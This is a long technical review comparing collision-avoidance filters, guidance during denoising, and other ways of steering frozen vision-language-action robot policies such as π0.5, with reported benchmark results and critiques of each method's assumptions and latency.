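*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) introduces AEGIS, which puts a filter after the VLA. A VLM reads the instruction and the camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object, depth cameras supply its 3D points, and AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper, and h is the distance between the two. The filter solves the quadratic program with k = 10, which takes about 0.36 ms per action.

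Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO. Across 1,600 episodes, AEGIS raised the share without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9% and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success improved because, without AEGIS, the robot often knocked over obstacles, which then blocked the target. But on the Long tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can lift the arm to heights rare in the training data, where the policy may behave erratically.

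The theorem states that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, yet 31% of episodes had a collision. The paper attributes these collisions to perception errors and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes that the ellipsoid fitted to the obstacle encloses all of it, which may not hold. To remove stray measurements, the program discards the 20% of points farthest from the center before fitting the ellipsoid, and on a wine bottle some of those points could be on the neck.

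*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a filter that finds the target without a separate VLM. It uses an attention head inside π0.5 that tends to focus on the object the gripper is approaching. The filter exempts that object and treats every other tracked object as an obstacle. If the attention signal is unclear, the filter exempts nothing. If no action satisfies every constraint, the robot stops.

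Averaged over the tests with fixed obstacles, the robot completed the task without a collision in 57% of episodes with KNOWS and 16% without a filter. With a simpler filter, which took the obstacle's identity and position from the simulator once at the start, the rate was 59%. When the obstacles moved, the rate was 56% with KNOWS and 26% with the simpler filter.

Park and colleagues call their barrier a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate, because they relaxed the usual condition for keeping two ellipsoids apart. They may be too cautious, since a flat plane still fits between the ellipsoids when their h is positive, so the two can't overlap. A weaker point is the filter's straight-line approximation of the change in h, which becomes less accurate as the movement gets larger.

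### Braking without leaving the path

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a filter shouldn't push the robot off the policy's planned path, because the policy may be unable to continue from the new position. The paper's filter, PACS, slows or stops the robot along that path.

PACS first turns the action chunk into the fastest trajectory that the arm can follow:

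minimize the total time, subject to passing through every planned position within the joints' limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

Up to 1,000 times a second, a program checks a short stretch of the robot's planned trajectory followed by a complete stop. It computes all the space the robot could occupy during that time, and all the space a person could reach within assumed speed and acceleration limits. If the two don't overlap, the robot continues. Otherwise the robot carries out the stop from the last plan that passed, so it always has a verified stop available. For tasks that require contact, the program allows an overlap if the robot's kinetic energy is below an injury threshold.

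Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took a block from someone's hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. They ran 30 trials for each combination of policy and task. Average success was 79% without PACS and 80% with it. The robot broke the safety condition in 56% of time steps without PACS and in none with it. Breaking the condition means that a dangerous contact was possible, not that one happened. SmolVLA, a small VLA that was one of the policies tested, succeeded at the handover in 77% of trials without PACS and 80% with it.

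A barrier-function filter did much worse than PACS on the sorting task, with 43% success against 80%, a gap of almost three standard errors. In simulation, with contact banned for both methods, the filter averaged 4% success over three tasks and PACS averaged 69%. The headline advantage of 68 points comes from a version of PACS that could make gentle contact, while the filter could not.

PACS works well around people because they usually move away, but if a shelf blocks the path, the robot stops and stays there. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work.

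### Enforcing the rule during denoising

SafeFlow, from Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Flow Matching*, adds a correction u to the velocity v at each denoising step. It looks for the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition at every position s on the path:

minimize |u|² subject to ∇h(s) · (v + u) + φ · h(s) ≥ 0

An ordinary barrier rule keeps a safe state safe, but denoising starts from random noise, so some positions will start inside obstacles. For those positions, SafeFlow makes φ grow without limit as denoising approaches its end. If a position is 3 cm inside an obstacle, h must rise by at least 0.3 m per unit of denoising time when φ = 10, and by at least 3 m when φ = 100. In theory, every position is outside the obstacles by the end of denoising.

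Dai and colleagues generated 1,000 paths for a point robot in a plane and 1,000 for a seven-joint arm. SafeFlow raised the share of collision-free paths from 11% to 100% for the point robot and from 14% to 100% for the arm. Classifier guidance, a soft method, reached 10% and 28%. These results directly compare a push with a limit, although other guidance strengths might have given better results. SafeFlow took about 1.5 times as long as the unguided planner for the point robot and nearly three times as long for the arm. The tests measured how closely the paths' endpoints matched the training data, but not whether a robot completed a manipulation task.

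English and colleagues brought the idea to a VLA. At each denoising step, their method solves this problem for the change ΔA to π0.5's chunk of ten actions:

minimize |ΔA|² subject to h_j ≥ (1 − γ) · h_(j−1) for j = 1, …, 10

Here h_j is the gripper's predicted clearance after action j, minus a 1 cm margin. With γ set to 0.9, a gripper with 5 cm of clearance may move up to 3.6 cm closer to an obstacle in one action. The solver can prevent a collision at the eighth action by slightly changing the earlier ones. The next denoising step starts from the corrected chunk.

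On SafeLIBERO with fixed obstacles, the three methods produced these changes in π0.5's results:

| Method | Source of obstacle positions | Episodes without a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, all gripper movements | Cameras | 17.1% to 68.9% | 57.8% to 67.5% |
| AEGIS, no gripper rotation | Cameras | 18.7% to 77.9% | 50.9% to 68.1% |
| KNOWS | Cameras | 17.7% to 72.6% | 56.4% to 69.3% |
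| Correction during denoising | Simulator | 18.7% to 82.8% | 50.9% to 81.6% |

English and colleagues compare their results with those for AEGIS without rotation. The largest difference was on the Long tasks, where success was 76.8% with their method and 43.8% with AEGIS. They argue that last-moment corrections add up over a long task, pushing the robot further from familiar situations.

That may be right, but their robot apparently also had more time. Hu and colleagues ended each Object episode after 300 steps, while English and colleagues report an average of 306 steps across those tasks and 484 on one of them. Some of their averages on the Long tasks also exceed Hu and colleagues' limit of 550. More time gives a policy more chances to finish, and exact obstacle positions make collisions easier to avoid, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from acting during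 denoising.

Even with exact positions and a hard constraint, 17% of episodes had a collision. The method models only the gripper and treats obstacles as spheres. In one Object task with the obstacle near the target, it avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. English and colleagues suspect that, by using simplified shapes, they underestimated how much room the gripper needed.

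### Drafting the path first

A half-denoised path is still partly noise, so forcing it to obey a limit can distort it. *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) calls one result a "local trap", where some positions get stuck at the edge of an obstacle while the rest of the path moves on. Every position is safe, but the path has a gap, and a robot that jumped across it could hit the obstacle.

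SafeFlowMatcher avoids this by first generating a draft without any safety constraint, usually in one step. It then corrects the draft over several more steps, solving this problem for each position:

minimize |u − ṽ|² + r² subject to ∇h · u + c · sgn(h − m) · |h − m|^ρ + w · r ≥ 0

The velocity ṽ is the network's output multiplied by a factor that fades to zero, and m is a safety margin. The constants c and ρ determine how quickly an unsafe position must become safe. The slack r lets a position break the rule early in the correction, when a strict rule might require a large, sudden change. Its weight w falls to zero before the end, after which the rule is strict.

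Yang and colleagues prove that a position whose h is below the margin by d when the slack ends will reach the margin within a time of

d^(1−ρ) / (c(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.5 and c = 1, correcting a shortfall of 4 cm takes up to 0.4 of the correction phase, and correcting one of 9 cm takes up to 0.6. If the slack ends halfway through the phase, the 4 cm shortfall is corrected by 0.9, but the 9 cm shortfall may last until 1.1, after the phase has ended. Doubling c halves both recovery times. The guarantee therefore requires a c large enough for the worst draft the network might produce.

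Yang and colleagues report safer and smoother paths than earlier planners on maze, locomotion and manipulation tasks. Song and colleagues point out that neither SafeFlow nor SafeFlowMatcher has been tested with a generalist policy.

### Filter or guidance?

The main argument for a final filter is that nothing after it can undo its correction. Engineers can also analyze a short rule much more easily than a neural network.

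But a filter that checks only the next action may intervene too late. If a gripper heads straight for a flat panel, a barrier filter shortens each movement until the arm has almost stopped. The closest permitted action never includes a sideways step, because the policy didn't command one. The robot then gets stuck, much as it would in a field's local minimum. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* raises the same objection and uses a filter that keeps the barrier as a hard constraint but adds a soft term to the objective, favoring actions that lead around the obstacle and back to the planned path.

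Guidance can change the whole action chunk while the policy is still choosing a route, so it can begin a detour earlier than a filter can. Filters can raise or lower the success rate. AEGIS and KNOWS raised it by about 10 and 13 points on SafeLIBERO, where collisions often ruined the task, but the barrier filter in Römer and colleagues' tests lowered it sharply. The effect seems to depend on how well the policy recovers after a correction and how much collisions reduced success without the filter.

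The post-hoc program that OmniGuide beat in the real-arm collision tests used cuRobo to adjust the policy's finished trajectory. It minimized a weighted sum of four costs:

- moving away from the policy's planned joint positions, with a weight of 100
- colliding with an obstacle, with a weight of 10 million
- exceeding the joints' limits, with a weight of 0.1
- ending far from the goal

It ran two rounds of random sampling followed by 100 rounds of gradient-based improvement.

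The huge collision weight penalizes collisions but doesn't forbid them. The search starts from the policy's trajectory, and if that trajectory runs through the middle of a box, small improvements may not move it out. The robot then executes whatever trajectory the search has found by the last round, even if it still collides. With an accurate map, a barrier filter would keep the gripper outside the box, and a verified-stop method like PACS, if extended to static obstacles, would stop the arm in front of it.

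Song and colleagues cite Römer and colleagues' paper as an example of the post-hoc approach, as well as AEGIS, but they tested neither filter. Their result is evidence that guidance can beat one kind of trajectory optimizer, but not that it beats the best filters. A fairer comparison would include PACS and a barrier filter, and would measure both time taken and collisions, because a filter can avoid every collision by stopping the robot until someone removes the obstacle.

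### What a proof assumes

The guarantee holds only if the geometry is correct. Suppose a reconstruction error makes a shelf appear 2 cm farther away than it is. With γ = 0.2, the rule lets the measured clearance shrink by 20% per step, from 5 cm to 4, 3.2, 2.56, 2.05 and 1.64 cm. The gripper hits the shelf on the fifth step, although every step obeyed the rule. A safety margin prevents this only if it is larger than the error, and a large margin keeps the robot from working close to anything.

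A guarantee must cover every relevant obstacle and every part of the robot's body. AEGIS constrains the distance between the gripper and one object, and its proof doesn't cover a second object or the elbow. Multi-link filters, such as the one in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), address part of this problem, but the robot can still hit an object that its cameras miss.

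Most of these barrier methods assume the gripper moves exactly as commanded. With k = 10, a gripper approaching at the maximum speed of 0.5 m/s from 5 cm away must decelerate at 5 m/s². If the arm can decelerate at only 2 m/s², it needs 6.25 cm to stop and hits the obstacle. PACS accounts for braking, sensor delay and bounded measurement errors, but its proof doesn't hold if a person moves faster than the assumed maximum.

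Steps must be small enough, because a rule that checks only separate positions can miss a crossing between them. If one action takes the gripper from 5 cm in front of a thin panel to 6 cm behind it, h is positive at both positions.

A guarantee requires that at least one action is permitted, and there may be none if two obstacles close in from opposite sides. KNOWS stops the robot in this case, but a moving object can still hit the stopped arm.

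### A field followed by a filter

A robot could combine a guidance field that steers the policy toward chunks that rarely need correction with a filter that checks each action before the robot carries it out. The guarantee would come from the filter alone. No one appears to have published a test of a soft guidance field followed by a hard filter on a VLA, though some systems come close. The route-guided filter adds its soft term after the policy has generated an action, while English and colleagues enforce a hard rule during denoising without a separate final check.

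*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a hard check and a learned ranking instead of a guidance field. A VLA and other planners propose several action chunks, and a learned model predicts how much progress and risk each would bring. A separate check rejects any chunk that breaks the robot's geometric or mechanical limits. If no chunks remain, the robot stops, backs up, tries a new set of proposals or asks a person for help, in that order.

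In 600 simulated episodes of LIBERO's Long tasks, the full system's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than with the hard check alone (p ≈ 0.014). This suggests that a soft preference can help a robot choose among permitted actions. The full system's success rate was also 3 percentage points higher than with the ranking alone, but that difference could be due to chance.

Zhong and colleagues also point out that errors in the learned ranking can change which permitted chunk the robot chooses, but can't make the hard check accept a forbidden one. The same would be true of a field followed by a filter if the filter had its own reliable information about the scene. If both used the same reconstruction, neither would account for an obstacle missing from it.

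## Can guidance react in time to a moving obstacle?

Guidance can steer a robot around a slow-moving obstacle, but a fast-moving hand can reach the arm before the policy generates a new action chunk. Computing a guided chunk takes time, and the robot usually takes even longer to carry it out.

### What guidance adds to the computing time

A VLA is fairly slow even without guidance. *πR²* (Park and Tulsiani, 2026) timed GR00T N1.7 on an RTX A6000 graphics card. Preparing the images and running the VLM took about 60 ms, and four denoising steps took about 80 ms, so the model could generate about seven chunks a second.

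Guidance lengthens denoising because each step needs a backward pass. Black and colleagues found that π0.5, with five denoising steps, took 76 ms per chunk without guidance and 97 ms with the guidance they use to join successive chunks, or about 4 ms more per step. This is a fairly clean measurement of the added time because their energy compares one list of actions with another and needs no scene reconstruction.

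OmniGuide has more to compute. Song and colleagues report that it lowers the control frequency from 30 Hz to about 15 Hz on a single RTX 5090, which also runs VGGT and CLIP. If those are the rates at which the program can generate chunks, each chunk takes about 67 ms instead of 33 ms. The scene reconstruction runs in parallel with the VLA's main computation, which reduces the delay it adds. Denoising can't start until the VLM has processed the images, so the program can locate the obstacles during that time.

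VLS denoises a batch of chunks and, with a diffusion policy, makes four guided updates at each denoising step instead of one. Larger batches raise its success rate, but Liu and colleagues name latency as a limitation. In Black and colleagues' tests with π0.5, a competing method that generates a batch of 16 candidates and keeps one that continues the previous chunk well took about 220 ms, 2.3 times as long as their guidance. A larger batch may therefore produce a better plan, but the scene may have changed by the time the plan is ready.

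### The commitment problem

Once a robot starts a chunk of actions, it normally finishes the part it planned to execute before using a new camera image. Jiang and colleagues call this the commitment problem. Guidance during denoising doesn't solve it, because the program computes every adjustment before the robot starts the chunk.

In OmniGuide's setup, π0.5 plans 15 actions and the robot executes 8 of them. At an assumed 15 actions a second, those 8 take 0.53 seconds, during which a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 53 cm. The collision field reaches only 15 cm from a surface, so the hand could start well outside the field and hit the arm before the policy receives another image.

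The worst case is a hand that starts moving just after the cameras take a picture. If each chunk takes 67 ms to compute and the robot waits for it, the delay has three parts:

- 0.07 s to finish computing a chunk from the old image
- 0.53 s to carry out its 8 actions
- 0.07 s to compute a chunk from the new image

The total is 0.67 seconds, or 67 cm of hand movement. Removing all the time that guidance adds would only reduce this to 60 cm, while executing 2 actions per chunk instead of 8 would reduce it to 27 cm. Replanning more often is therefore more useful here than faster guidance. But each new chunk may follow a different route, so frequent replanning can make the arm jerk back and forth.

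The field also treats a moving hand as stationary, because it compares all 15 predicted positions with the obstacles in the latest image. An engineer could estimate the hand's velocity and shift the obstacle's assumed position forward for each future action. For the fifth action, a third of a second ahead, the hand would be 33 cm further along. This would help when the hand moves steadily, but not when a person suddenly changes direction.

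Song and colleagues consider 15 Hz fast enough and cite their test with a person blocking the arm. OmniGuide did well in that test, but ten trials don't establish how fast a hand can move before the robot fails to avoid it.

### Generating each action as the robot moves

Jiang and colleagues avoid most of this delay by changing how the policy generates actions. An ordinary flow-matching policy starts from noise and denoises a whole chunk before the robot moves. Their streaming policy starts from the robot's last action, and each step of the generation process produces the next action for the robot to execute:

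a(t + Δt) = a(t) + Δt · (policy's drift + guidance) + random noise

Here t is clock time, not denoising time. The guidance is 2ε∇ log u, the exact correction for a noisy sampler described earlier. Within a chunk, the policy keeps using the same observation history, but the program recalculates the guidance at every action. The guidance can therefore follow a moving obstacle even when the policy's observations are slightly old.

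Jiang and colleagues estimate the future cost behind this correction in two ways.

**Parallel rollouts** are the short simulated continuations described earlier. The program generates several dozen of them with the policy's own random dynamics, then works backward through the simulated steps to find how to change the current action. This requires no training beyond the policy itself, but it can't detect a collision that would happen after the last simulated step.

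A trained critic is a network that learns to predict the result of such rollouts from the current action, the observation history and the obstacle's position. While the robot is moving, the program needs only the network's gradient, which is faster to compute than the rollouts. The best version predicts a collision risk based on the closest distance and the angle of approach. This departs from the exact theory but worked better than a critic trained on accumulated distance costs. For either kind of critic, engineers must know in advance what sort of obstacles the robot will face.

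### What the streaming tests found

Jiang and colleagues first tested Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They trained the policies only on collision-free demonstrations, then added obstacles. In Intercept, an obstacle moves toward the middle of the robot's path. In Oscillate, it moves back and forth around the path, and in Chase it follows the robot. The success rates were:

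| Method | Intercept | Oscillate | Chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked diffusion policy with guidance | 72% | 38% | 12% |
| Chunked flow policy with guidance | 76% | 50% | 8% |
| Streaming policy with simple repulsion | 64% | 54% | 30% |
| Streaming policy with trained critic | 76% | 68% | 30% |
| Streaming policy with parallel rollouts | 68% | 56% | 36% |

Streaming had no clear advantage when the obstacle moved predictably, but it greatly improved results in Chase. Most of that gain seems to come from streaming itself, since a simple push away from the obstacle already reached 30% success. Even the best method failed in nearly two-thirds of the Chase trials.

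Slow computation doesn't explain why the chunked policies did so badly. In a related test with fixed obstacles, the chunked diffusion policy took an average of 91.5 ms per action and the chunked flow policy 7.8 ms. Both generate 8 actions at once, so the robot waits about 730 ms for a diffusion chunk and 62 ms for a flow chunk. The flow policy was more than ten times as fast, yet it did no better in Chase. The streaming methods took 11 to 18 ms per action, longer than the chunked flow policy, but the robot could use each action immediately.

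Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that shorter chunks reduce the delay, but their chunked policies executed 8 actions at a time. A chunked policy that executed 2 at a time would have been a stronger baseline. Their figures for each method use the guidance strength that gave it the highest success rate.

With fixed obstacles, by contrast, the chunked policies averaged 60% and 57% on three simulated arm tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, with 100 trials per task. Streaming averaged 77% with the critic, 49% with parallel rollouts and 27% with simple repulsion. Committing to a chunk does little harm when nothing moves, and guidance can use the whole chunk to plan a detour. The rollouts covered only four steps, which was often too short to find a way around an obstacle in the middle of the path.

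The researchers then tested a real Panda arm, with 20 trials per setting:

| Method | Slow, steady obstacle | Slow, varied obstacle | Fast obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked diffusion policy with guidance | 65% | 25% | 5% |
| Streaming policy with simple repulsion | 40% | 65% | 55% |
| Streaming policy with parallel rollouts | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Streaming policy with trained critic | 90% | 75% | 65% |

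The chunked policy often reacted only when the obstacle was already close, or swerved so abruptly that it disrupted the task. With a fast obstacle, it succeeded in 1 of 20 trials, while streaming with simple repulsion succeeded in 11 (p ≈ 0.001). The critic succeeded in 13, which is too close to 11 to show that better guidance helped at that speed. Better guidance helped with the slow, steady obstacle, where the rollouts and the critic each succeeded 18 times and simple repulsion only 8.

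In another test, the robot had to grasp a particular part of a mug, such as its handle. The chunked policy succeeded in 85% of trials and the streaming methods in 90% to 95%. With a stationary target, faster reactions made little difference.

### Can a VLA do the same?

Jiang and colleagues used small policies trained for particular tasks. Their method also requires a policy trained to generate actions in this form, so engineers can't apply it directly to π0.5 or GR00T, which start from noise and denoise a whole chunk.

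Park and Tulsiani fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 to use a similar scheme. Their version keeps a list of upcoming actions in which the next ones are almost clean and those further ahead are still mostly noise. Each denoising step finishes the next few actions and slightly refines the rest, and the program then adds fresh noise at the end of the list. This lets the robot replan 25 times a second instead of about 7. Success rose by up to 23% in simulation and 30% on a real robot compared with the strongest alternative.

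The policy may react to a moving obstacle more slowly than its 25 Hz rate suggests. It receives new readings from the robot's joints every 40 ms, but the VLM processes images separately and more slowly. The policy can therefore respond quickly when an object slips or the arm bumps into something, but it may still be using an old image of a hand that hasn't touched the arm yet. In principle, a guidance field with its own fast tracker could supply the hand's latest position at each denoising step.

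### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues developed real-time chunking to remove the pauses between action chunks. It does this through guidance and works with a frozen VLA. The program starts computing the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. If the computation takes as long as d actions, it starts d actions before the robot needs the new chunk (*Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, 2026).

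Without guidance, the two chunks may not fit together. If the old chunk passes above an obstacle and the new one passes below it, switching between them makes the arm jump. Averaging the two can be worse, because the average may lead into the obstacle. Black and colleagues therefore guide the new chunk toward the unexecuted part of the old one, which is equivalent to using the energy

L = ½ · Σ w_i · |Ã_i − Y_i|²

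where Ã_i is action i in the new chunk's clean estimate, Y_i is the old chunk's action for the same moment, and w_i is a weight. The method is ordinary guidance with an energy defined over actions instead of 3D space.

Suppose a chunk has 50 actions, the robot executes 25 before switching, and the delay is 6. The first 6 actions each have a weight of 1, because the robot will have carried out their old versions before the new chunk is ready. The weight then falls gradually, to 0.88 for the seventh action and 0.19 for the sixteenth. The last 25 have no counterpart in the old chunk, so their weight is 0 and the policy can choose them freely.

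Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. Across 480 episodes, they compared it with pausing between chunks and with averaging overlapping chunks. Real-time chunking completed work fastest at every delay, and adding 100 or 200 ms of latency didn't slow it down. With the same added latency, averaging made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

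Even when chunks join smoothly, the robot is still committed to the actions in each one. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that these actions can stop matching the scene while the robot carries them out, and trains the policy to correct for this. With real-time chunking, the robot reacts sooner only if it executes fewer actions from each chunk. In Black and colleagues' simulated tests, success rose steadily as they reduced that number.

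These experiments used guidance only to join chunks, without an obstacle field. Adding one would be simple mathematically, because the program could sum the two energies and compute their gradient in one backward pass. But the energies would conflict whenever a hand moved into the old path, since the joining energy would pull the new chunk toward that path and the obstacle energy would push it away. The program would have to reduce the weights w_i when the old plan became unsafe.

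Neither energy could change the first 6 actions. At 50 actions a second, these last 0.12 seconds, and a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 12 cm in that time. To respond within that time, the robot needs a faster check on the finished actions, such as PACS, which can run up to 1,000 times a second and brake the arm without waiting for the policy.

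## How does guidance compare with other ways of steering a frozen policy?

Guidance fields need access to every denoising step and slow the robot down. Several other ways of steering a frozen policy need less access or less computation, but few of them let an engineer tell the robot where not to go.

### Choosing among finished actions

V-GPS (Value-Guided Policy Steering) has the policy generate several actions, scores each one with a value function (a critic that predicts how well the task will go), and executes the best. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2025) trained the value function by offline reinforcement learning, which uses existing recordings instead of new attempts on the robot. V-GPS doesn't change the policy's weights, so one value function can serve many policies. V-GPS improved five policies with different architectures, over a total of 12 tasks.

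Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, replaced the value function with a verifier built on a 7-billion-parameter VLM. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It samples a few actions from the policy.
2. It takes a majority vote on whether the gripper should be open or closed.
3. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the movements and rotations in those samples.
4. It draws new candidates from the Gaussian, which is much cheaper than running the policy again.
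5. The verifier scores the candidates, and the robot executes the best one.

To train the verifier, Kwok and colleagues had a policy propose actions for recorded situations. In each pair, the proposal closer to the human operator's action counted as better. This produced 20 million comparisons without human labeling.

On a real arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, OpenVLA succeeded in 60% of 40 trials with RoboMonkey, 35% alone, and 30% with V-GPS. The gain with RoboMonkey is a little over two standard errors, but the drop with V-GPS could easily be chance. RoboMonkey takes about 650 ms to score 16 candidate actions, so the robot makes only about 1.5 decisions a second.

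Selection can't produce an action that nobody proposes. If the policy generates a suitable action with probability p, the chance that N samples include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sampled action has probability p = 0.001 of being suitable, 16 samples include a suitable one 1.6% of the time, and reaching 50% takes 693 samples. This is why drawing more samples didn't help π0.5 find the right pack of butter in Gökmen and colleagues' test.

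RoboMonkey's Gaussian can produce candidates slightly outside the range of the policy's own samples. If four samples move the gripper 10, 11, 12 and 13 mm, a candidate at 14 mm is quite likely, but one at 20 mm almost never appears. The Gaussian can also add bad candidates. If two samples go 2 cm left around a bottle and two go 2 cm right, about a third of the new candidates will be within 1 cm of straight ahead, and the verifier has to reject them.

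One advantage of selection over guidance is that the score doesn't need a gradient, so an engineer could rank chunks with a collision checker that returns only yes or no. OmniGuide's optional noise-selection stage also uses selection, but it ranks rough drafts instead of finished chunks.

### Changing the starting noise

A flow-matching policy always turns the same starting noise into the same action chunk, so choosing the noise determines the action. The hard part is finding noise that produces a useful action.

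One way to steer a frozen policy is to mix a rough version of the desired movement with random noise and let the policy denoise the mixture. DemoDiffusion does this with a human hand movement, which it first converts into a movement of the robot's gripper. The policy then adapts that movement to the scene. If too much noise is added, the person's movement is lost, but with too little, the robot copies errors in that movement. DemoDiffusion did worse than OmniGuide on the imitation tasks.

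Flow Reversal Steering avoids the random mixing. It starts from a rough reference action, such as moving the gripper straight to the left, and runs the policy's update backward:

A(τ−δ) = A(τ) − δ · v(A(τ), o)

This leads from the reference action at τ = 1 to a particular noise at τ = 0. Ordinary denoising from that noise would recover the reference exactly if the steps were infinitely small. With ten steps, the errors leave the result between the reference and the policy's usual action, which is the method's purpose.

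The more confident the policy is, the further it pulls the action back. Suppose the action is one number, the policy's actions have a Gaussian distribution, and the network is ideal. Ten steps backward and ten forward then preserve 77% of the distance between the reference and the policy's average action if the standard deviation is 1, but only 38% if it is 0.1. The method therefore has the least effect on a policy that is confidently wrong. This fits the butter test, in which π0.5 still went to another object from 30 of 32 random starts under Flow Reversal Steering.

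On the LIBERO tasks, Tang and colleagues also tried executing the VLM's crude movements directly, which lowered success overall. Partial noising, the approach DemoDiffusion uses, raised success by at least 10 points on 4 of the 42 tasks that π0.5 almost never completed, while Flow Reversal Steering did so on 11.

DSRL (Diffusion Steering via Reinforcement Learning), which Andrew Wagenmaker and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns which noise to give a frozen VLA. A small network chooses the noise based on the robot's observation, and a critic learns from the robot's attempts to predict the reward from each choice. Training then shifts the small network toward noise with high predicted reward. The method only has to supply the VLA's noise and observe the result, but trial and error is slow if the robot almost never succeeds at first.

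Tang and colleagues had a person steer a real robot by giving one rough direction per chunk, and used Flow Reversal Steering to record the noise that produced each action. A small network then learned to imitate this noise from 10 successful attempts per task. Training took less than a minute and about 1 GB of memory, and raised average success over six tasks by 60 percentage points. An equally small network trained to output the actions directly failed completely. When the noise network makes a mistake, the VLA still turns its output into a plausible movement, whereas nothing corrects the other network's mistakes before they reach the robot.

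### Changing internal activations

Changing the activations between a network's layers can redirect the policy, but an engineer first has to find out which changes are useful.

Gökmen and colleagues' method, Contrastive Direction Steering (CDS), adds offsets to the activations that represent the action chunk inside π0.5's action expert:

h ← h + α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + α₆₄b₆₄

Here h is the activations, each b is a learned direction, and each α is its strength. The program adds the same offsets at every denoising step. CDS is therefore close to a guidance field, but it adds its offsets to activations inside the network.

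To learn the directions, Gökmen and colleagues added each one to the frozen network in many scenes and compared the resulting changes in velocity. Training used existing demonstrations without labels and rewarded directions whose effect was similar in every scene and different from the effects of the other 63. After training, they measured how far each direction moved the gripper.

The simpler version of CDS looks up the best single direction. Suppose the gripper's planned endpoint should move 6 cm forward, and one direction moves it 2 cm forward and 0.5 cm left at a strength of 1. The formula sets the strength to 2.8, which leaves the endpoint about 1.5 cm from its target. The better-performing version adjusts the strengths of all 64 directions with two gradient steps. Replacing the learned directions with random ones left success on the 62 difficult tasks at 4.9%, no better than π0.5 alone.

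CDS steers only toward a target position. Its optimized version already computes a gradient through the denoising and the robot's geometry, so an engineer could presumably add a collision energy, but Gökmen and colleagues didn't test this.

COAST learns from the policy's own successes and failures. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, recorded the activations of one layer during 15 attempts at a task. For the successful attempts, they computed a matrix called a conceptor:

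C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

R is the covariance of the activations and I is the identity matrix. The conceptor keeps directions in which the activations vary a lot and shrinks the rest, with α setting the cutoff. COAST computes a second conceptor from the failed attempts and combines the two into a filter that favors directions present in the successes and absent from the failures.

If the success conceptor keeps 90% of a direction and the failure conceptor keeps 10%, the combined filter keeps 82%. If both conceptors keep 90%, the filter keeps only 10%, because that direction doesn't distinguish success from failure. The program then blends the filtered activations with the original ones so that the policy still works.

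The best version of COAST raised π0.5's average success on ten long LIBERO tasks from 43% to 80%. On seven RoboCasa tasks, GR00T N1.5 improved from 59% to 75%. The LIBERO test used an early checkpoint of π0.5 because the finished model rarely failed. Miao and colleagues say they ran 30 test trials per task, but COAST's LIBERO results are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests they ran 15. Even with 15 trials per task, chance couldn't explain a 37-point gain.

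*SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy's activations to detect dangerous requests. A VLM listed concepts in the robot's training scenes, such as "bowl" and "gasoline". A language model then wrote sample instructions about each concept and rated how harmful the concept was. The main direction of variation in the policy's activations on those instructions represents the concept.

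While the robot runs, the program breaks the current activations into a few concepts. It multiplies the strength of each harmful concept by its rating and adds up the products. If the total exceeds a threshold, the program weakens the most dangerous concepts. For example, if "gasoline" has a strength of 0.6 and a rating of 0.9, it contributes 0.54 to the total. With a threshold of 0.4, the program would intervene, and reducing the concept's strength by 80% would leave it at 0.12.

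Wen and colleagues report that this cut the success rate of harmful instructions and attacks by more than 70% while maintaining performance on ordinary tasks. But a concept has no position, so the score can reflect that gasoline is involved without indicating whether the robot is moving the can toward the stove or away from it. It also can't keep an elbow 5 cm from a shelf. A guidance field has the opposite weakness, since it would let the robot put the can on the stove as long as the arm touched nothing it shouldn't.

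### Rewording the instruction

The least intrusive way to steer a VLA is to rephrase the instruction. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) reports that on one simulated task, π0.5 succeeded in 100% of trials when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Common wording isn't always best. On another stove task, π0.5 succeeded in 100% of trials with "fire up the stove" and 6% with "turn on the stove".

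Their method finds useful wordings in advance:

1. A VLM writes many versions of the instructions for a set of training tasks.
2. The frozen policy tries them in simulation. For tasks without a simulator, the program instead compares the policy's gripper commands with a human operator's.
3. A language model reads the scores and writes 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" instead of "dish".
4. When someone gives the robot a new instruction, another model rewrites it once according to the rules.

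On 12 tasks that hadn't contributed to the rules, this raised π0's success rate by about 4 to 6 percentage points. That is a relative gain of 16% to 27%, because π0 began at only 23% to 26%. On LIBERO tasks that π0.5 had seen in fine-tuning, success rose from 93.6% to 97.8%, but on unfamiliar tasks it didn't change. All the tests were in simulation.

Fixed rules for rewording instructions can't account for every quirk in how a policy responds. Adding "purple" to an instruction about an eggplant raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. Rewording also works only if the instruction affects what the policy does. On LIBERO tasks outside π0.5's fine-tuning data, even convoluted instructions made no measurable difference, which Watts and Cui take as a sign that the policy largely ignores language there.

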